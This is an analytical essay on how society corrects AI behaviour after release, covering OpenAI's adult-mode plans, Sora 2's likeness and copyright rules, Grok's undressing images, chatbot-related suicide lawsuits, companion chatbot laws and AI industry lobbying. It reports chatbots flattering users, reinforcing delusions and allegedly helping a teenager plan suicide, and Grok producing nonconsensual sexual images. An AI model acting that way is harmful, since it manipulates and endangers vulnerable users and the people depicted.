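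In a test on new answers, scores based on these criteria identified the answer an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time. They matched the order of two answers in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Defaults built this way would probably suit the average participant much better than they would suit many of the actual participants.

### What happened to adult content

OpenAI seemed likely to give the survey participants what they wanted on erotica, since it already agreed with them in principle. On October 14, 2025, less than two months after OpenAI published the study, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He hadn't told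 his staff, according to The Decoder, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced outside experts to advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI. When OpenAI briefed them on adult mode in January 2026, all of them objected. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given roughly 12 million of them access to erotic content.

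OpenAI kept working on the feature, but in early March it delayed the launch again, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month it put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from all three groups. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) adds that it came amid concerns about the company's reputation and harm to society, while executives were trying to drop peripheral projects. Android Authority reported that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it wanted to study the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the feature still had no launch date and the existing limits remained in place.

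The advisers had considered children's safety and emotional reliance, which OpenAI itself notes the survey participants didn't weigh when they judged erotica. The public might well have changed its mind after hearing about the 12% error rate, so the decision to stop doesn't necessarily go against what people want. But OpenAI didn't ask them again. It announced the feature before the council had formally reviewed it, continued after the council unanimously objected, and stopped once staff and investors had objected too. Nobody outside the company can tell which objection was decisive.

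### The case for letting the company decide

OpenAI's defenders can point out that somebody has to interpret conflicting reactions. The sexist manager needs one answer, and a majority vote wouldn't always produce a fair one. Employees who have followed a problem for months may also know of risks that survey participants have never heard of. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough. It also argues that more capable AI won't remove the need for such decisions, because intelligence alone can't settle which values should take priority.

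OpenAI also publishes its rules, so people can challenge them and can tell whether a behavior they dislike is a mistake or a deliberate choice. The flattery that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, for example, had broken a published rule. One user on OpenAI's community forum argued that the model was also departing from published policy on adult content, under the heading "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." In the Model Spec, OpenAI has committed to making ChatGPT's responses benefit users instead of maximizing revenue or time on the site. Critics can quote this commitment whenever the company sets a target for daily users.

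Publishing rules is better than keeping them secret, but it has limits. The public learned about the two watermark surveys from a newspaper, more than a year after OpenAI ran them. OpenAI also said in February 2025 that it would no longer publish a blog post about every change to the Model Spec, so people who want to object have to keep checking the document. A critic who finds a bad rule can only try to persuade the company that wrote it to change it.

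Users can also leave, as some did over GPT-5.2 Instant. Leaving is less useful to someone attached to GPT-4o, because no other company could offer that model, and it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know who wrote an essay.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution and to the court rulings that interpret one. This comparison weakens its case, because in most constitutional systems the people who run the government can't also amend the constitution by themselves and judge complaints. The defense shows why a company may need to make the first decision about a default, but not why the company should be the only one to review it.

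### Giving the public more power after release

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report specific bad experiences with an AI system, an organization looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. People who don't use the product can also file reports, so the mother who complained to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's delusions could have used such a system. The researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

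They take their main model from medicine. In the United States, people can report health problems after a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analyzed the VAERS reports and found that the higher risk was mainly among younger men, a pattern no single doctor could have seen from a few patients.

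Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender it is about, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no new enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the database, and they blame its focus on settling one complaint at a time. A complaint system at OpenAI could have the same weakness if the company answered each complaint without looking for patterns across them.

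In April 2025, social media arguably helped count complaints about ChatGPT's flattery. Likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many people had the same problem, and examples of it were funny enough to spread. Reddit threads about users who had developed spiritual delusions described more serious harm, but readers encountered them as individual stories. The delusions were also harder to fix, because they had developed over weeks of conversation and OpenAI couldn't undo them by restoring the previous month's model. Still, a reporting system could pick up problems whether or not people found them funny enough to share.

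Reports are also biased if groups report harm at different rates. Suppose a chatbot harms 1 in 1,000 members of one group, and 10% of those harmed report it. It harms 4 in 1,000 members of another group, but only 2% of those harmed report it. For every 100,000 people in each group, the first sends 10 reports and the second sends 8, so the less affected group appears to have the bigger problem. Organizers can check a random sample of users to correct for this, or estimate how much reporting rates might differ. Fans of a model could also coordinate to flood the system with reports, so someone would have to verify at least some of them.

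What gets revised depends largely on who collects the reports of problems. If OpenAI collected them, it would know exactly when it had changed the model and could fix a problem at once, but it could also ignore the reports. A government agency or nonprofit would know less and would have to rely on publicity or legal pressure. Such outside pressure can work, as it did when a project called FairFare collected drivers' records of what ride-hailing companies paid them. Its figures helped drivers organize and led directly to legislation. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up appointments is in between, since it can collect its doctors' reports and demand changes from the vendor.

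Dai and colleagues argue that most research on "democratic" AI treats it too much like an election, in which the public helps choose the rules and then waits. Consent to being governed is supposed to continue after the vote, so people must be able to object to a system already in use and have the objection count. This is the right standard, but a reporting system run by OpenAI wouldn't meet it by itself, because the company could still say no even if users could object more effectively. OpenAI would give up some power only if it committed in advance to act when reports reached a certain level, for example by restoring the previous model while it investigated.

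Other researchers have looked at events where members of the public test AI together. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, participants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. At a smaller event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024, participants also explored how AI might be used in important areas of Black life. The researchers call the temporary groups that form around such tests "experimental publics". These groups can give developers examples of failures to fix, and they can also discuss what should count as a failure, who should control the system and whether they want it at all.

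In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to direct, and wanted experts to do most of the governing. The American philosopher John Dewey replied that experts can't know what people need unless people tell them, and that a public forms when people affected by the same problem find each other and work out what they want. OpenAI's review process is closer to Lippmann's view, because the public supplies reactions and experts decide what they mean.

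Public events reach few people, and beginners can find them overwhelming. Some participants in Las Vegas also worried that they were giving companies valuable data for free. As with the reports, developers can choose not to act on what they hear.

Discussion can uncover compromises that a count of reports can't. If a reporting system had existed when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, thousands of users might have reported the loss of the model as a harm, while relatives of other users reported the model itself as one. The totals wouldn't show which group was right. A meeting of both groups might at least establish what each feared and whether they could accept a compromise, such as keeping the model but limiting long emotional conversations. OpenAI could then ask a larger sample of people about the compromise before adopting it, and publish its reasons if it decided against their view.

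## Norms set by courts, lawmakers and rights holders

Courts, legislatures and copyright owners have more power over OpenAI than someone who dislikes a rule in its Model Spec, who can only try to persuade the company to change it. A judge can order OpenAI to change a product, and a film studio can sue over its characters. Norms set this way have a better claim to be society's own than anything OpenAI infers from its users' reactions. They also support part of OpenAI's argument, because in February 2023 the company said that one benefit of a gradual transition is that it allows time to put regulation in place.

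### Characters and faces in Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with sound, along with an app for sharing them. Living people had to opt in before others could use their likeness. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised users control over who could make videos with their face and voice, and said the company would try to block videos of public figures who hadn't joined. Owners of copyrighted characters, however, had to opt out if they didn't want their characters used, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches new AI video app spun from copyrighted content* (2025).

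Three days later, OpenAI changed the rule for characters. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid any use. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before the release, but releasing the app let the company "do more than just theorize."

OpenAI learned some things from the release. Altman reported that people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that many rights holders liked the idea of "interactive fan fiction" if they could set the terms. But OpenAI hardly needed a release to learn that studios would object to an opt-out rule. It had been discussing the policy with copyright owners for weeks, and Disney had reportedly opted out before the launch. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* notes that studios had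 also recently sued other companies over AI images and video.

The studios weren't satisfied with the promise either. On October 6, Charles Rivkin, the head of their trade group, said that infringing videos had proliferated and that preventing them was OpenAI's job, not the rights holders' (Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025)). Later that month, a Japanese trade group for publishers and animation studios made a similar point about Japanese law, under which a company generally needs permission first and can't avoid liability by letting owners object afterward.

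OpenAI's rule for living people was stricter, but at first it didn't work reliably. Users generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and Hollywood's main talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI "expressed regret" and said it had strengthened its safeguards, according to Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). In TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, Cranston says he was worried about all performers, not just himself. MPR News (2025) reports that the parties also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give Americans a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness.

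A newer question is how AI may depict people who have died. Sora 2 users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter, Bernice King, called "foolishness", and OpenAI paused all depictions of him on October 16. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI also let other estates ask it to stop using a public figure's likeness, but didn't make clear who would count as a public or historical figure. Zelda Williams had already asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams.

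This is the best candidate for a norm that people discovered through Sora. Many US states already let estates control commercial uses of a dead person's likeness, but few families had faced strangers making hundreds of realistic videos of a relative. But OpenAI adopted an opt-out rule for dead people two weeks after it had dropped one for cartoon characters. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, objects that such rules leave families to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal. This would have been much harder for a family without the King family's lawyers and famous name.

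Sora didn't last long enough to test the new rules. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which suggests that the opt-in rule had allowed Disney to sell its permission. By January, downloads of the app had fallen 45%. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, and the Disney deal ended before any money changed hands (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the end date for businesses' API access.

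OpenAI therefore closed Sora for reasons other than rejection by society. Closing it also didn't remove videos that people had already copied elsewhere. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reports that civil society groups criticized the lack of redress for harms that would outlast the app.

### Grok and the undressing of real people

Studios and famous actors had agents, lawyers and something OpenAI wanted, but most of the people in the dispute over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, had none of these. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit posted photos with Grok, and users began asking it to undress the people in them. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy* cites reporting that the women targeted ranged from apparently private citizens to famous actresses and the First Lady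 of the United States. Some of the images showed children.

On January 2, 2026, Grok's account posted that xAI was fixing lapses in its safeguards. A week later, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. This identified some of the people who were using Grok to digitally undress women, but *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that users could still do so.

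Governments then acted within days of each other. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. On January 12 the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and the next day France's commissioner for children said she had referred the images to prosecutors. India reported that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after Indian complaints (LexisNexis). California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14 (DW).

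Later that day, X said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating pictures of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes in places where this was illegal. Even so, the Philippines then became the third country to ban Grok, according to SpaceDaily. All three bans ended within weeks, after X promised better safeguards.

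xAI's block by location made the limits of each country's power unusually clear. The company didn't say which places the block covered (The Star, *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*, 2026). A law in the victim's country does little to protect her if the person making the image lives somewhere without such a law, because the image can still reach her colleagues.

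Five months later, *Wired* found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American politician, still available on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, put its legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. That gives the company an incentive to fix the problem, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes how far it still was from keeping its promise.

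Almost everyone knew without trying Grok that it shouldn't digitally undress strangers. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, before the dispute. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The dispute led governments to enforce this existing norm and extend it to the companies whose tools make the images. Within weeks, Britain brought into force a law against creating them. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. Its investigation of X has moved much more slowly than the January announcements, and Ofcom was still issuing news of it in October, nine months after opening it (Ofcom, 2026).

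### Chatbots and people in distress

Unlike sexual images posted on X, conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so harm may come to light only when a family reads the transcripts. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

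On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide that April and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to get help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission is stronger evidence than either side's account of the case, because the company was describing a fault in its own product.

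OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025, five weeks after the Raine suit and almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behavior in January 2026, and in August it introduced a version called ChatGPT for Teens. The timing suggests that OpenAI released the parental controls sooner because of the suit, though it was also facing questions from regulators and doesn't credit the suit.

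Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of teenagers and adults. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Proof of this would damage the case for iterative deployment, because the company would have known about the danger without needing the public to find it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, but these don't prove the allegation, because that version came out almost a year after the original GPT-4o.

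### What the companion chatbot laws require

Garcia campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, and took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that runs one has to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
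- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law took effect earlier, on November 5, 2025. It requires a similar procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders to users of every age. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks it.

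These laws are behavior norms in the full sense. Elected lawmakers wrote rules for how chatbots must act toward their users after people had lived with such chatbots, and companies can't change those rules on their own. It's hard to imagine a legislature in 2021 requiring software to remind a teenager every three hours that it isn't a person. The laws are therefore good evidence for OpenAI's claim that contact with AI helps society work out what it wants.

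Both laws also leave out much of what went wrong. Someone who depends on a chatbot usually knows that it is software, so a reminder may not change much. Neither law directly prohibits flattery. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted features designed to keep people talking, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but lawmakers removed that provision. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support because the bill had been weakened. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might amount to a ban on children using such tools at all. That was a reasonable worry, but technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill.

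### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general don't need new laws if they can use existing ones. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reported that 36 of them wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, and predicted many more suits by states in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and that month a coalition of attorneys general requested information from the company on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). British Columbia sued in September.

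On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The suits rest on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead their customers. They came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026)).

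OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The suits are so recent that no court has tested the allegations.

Besides money, the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developers can show that it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If the states win, agreeableness could become a legal problem as well as a breach of the Model Spec. But a consumer protection case depends largely on what a company told its customers, so OpenAI might satisfy a court partly with clearer warnings. The states and OpenAI could also settle the case by agreeing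 to rules that no legislature has debated.

### Who got a quick correction

The cases differ greatly in how long people waited for a change.

| Case | Time from release to revision | Who pressed for it | Who bore the harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters in Sora 2 | 3 days, to a promise of opt-in | Studios and other rights holders | Owners of the characters |
| Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora 2 | 16 days | His family and estate | His family |
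| Living performers in Sora 2 | 20 days | Bryan Cranston, his union and talent agencies | Performers whom users copied |
| Sexual images from Grok | About 3 weeks, with gaps months later | Governments, regulators and campaigners | Mostly women, and some children |
| Teenagers in distress using ChatGPT | 34 months, to parental controls | Families who sued, and regulators | Vulnerable users and their families |

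The last figure is measured from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Measuring from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 gives about 16 months, which may be fairer because most of the early suits are about that model.

Critics can fairly say that organized groups did best. A studio got a promise within days, while a grieving family had to hire lawyers and make its child's last conversations public. But the kind of harm also mattered. Most people harmed by Grok's images weren't organized, and they got a response in weeks because anyone could see the images and many countries already had laws against them. Blocking a named cartoon character is also easier than recognizing from a teenager's writing that he is in danger. Harms that are hidden, slow and hard to attribute to a chatbot will probably take longest to get a response, whoever suffers them.

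OpenAI's defenders can point out that outside bodies changed these products, and that specific cases helped them do it. Before Grok, a lawmaker worried about image generators would have had to guess which uses to prohibit. But nobody asked the women in the photographs or the Raine family whether they would serve as those cases, which is a stronger form of the consent objection. It also matters whether the release was needed to learn the lesson. OpenAI could have learned the studios' position by asking them, and xAI could have tested its image editor by trying to undress a consenting adult. The needs of lonely people in months-long conversations were much harder to foresee, so the argument for learning from use is strongest there, although that case also involved the worst harm.

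### How AI companies influence the law

Companies also try to shape the rules meant to correct them. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable AI models, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2026, the company proposed audits, incident reporting and ways for the public to contribute. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* complains that these proposals all resemble parts of the bill OpenAI had opposed. The article allows a more sympathetic reading, that OpenAI mainly objected to a state regulating such models instead of Congress.

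OpenAI's policy agenda of June 3, 2026 partly fits that reading. OpenAI (2026) supports three state laws on the most capable models, including New York's RAISE Act, but wants a federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. As worded, this wouldn't affect the companion chatbot laws, which deal with different harms. For teenagers, the company supports age checks, parental controls, regular risk assessments and independent audits. It also wants to criminalize the distribution of fake intimate images and to require labels that show where AI-generated audio and video came from. The labeling proposal doesn't cover text, so it would not require the watermark that OpenAI built for ChatGPT and withheld.

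Much of this is more demanding than current law, and it would be unfair to dismiss every company position as a trick. But OpenAI has also spent money to influence the law. OpenAI and Common Sense Media prepared rival California ballot measures on children and chatbots, then merged them in January 2026, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. The merged measure may protect children better than existing law, but most parents who want a different rule can't spend $10 million campaigning for one.

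The largest sums come from people at the companies. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors lighter regulation of AI, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave it $12.5 million that year, together about half of the $50.3 million it raised (NOTUS). By the end of March 2026 its total had reached $75.5 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

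OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside group speaks for it. The law treats company and personal donations separately, but that distinction is less persuasive politically, because a lawmaker deciding whether to regulate OpenAI is unlikely to ignore what its president might spend on the next election.

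Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival to Leading the Future that supports tighter regulation. Anthropic itself has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not use the money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores of New York (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). As a state legislator, Bores had written the RAISE Act, which OpenAI endorsed in its agenda that June. He lost his primary the same month, and said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Bot Mutiny also reports that a watchdog accused Leading the Future of breaking disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

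The AI industry's election spending was less effective in November. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge this was a sign that the industry had noticed its unpopularity. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the candidate they spent the most on in the general election. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, and that most of their money in competitive races went to supporting candidates who lost.

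Election results are a poor measure of influence, however. White argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of them, and a fearful legislator can drop a bill before the groups spend any money. Lawmakers removed the provision on addictive features from SB 243 in committee. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it deals with catastrophic risks and safety incidents and contains little about how a chatbot should treat its users.
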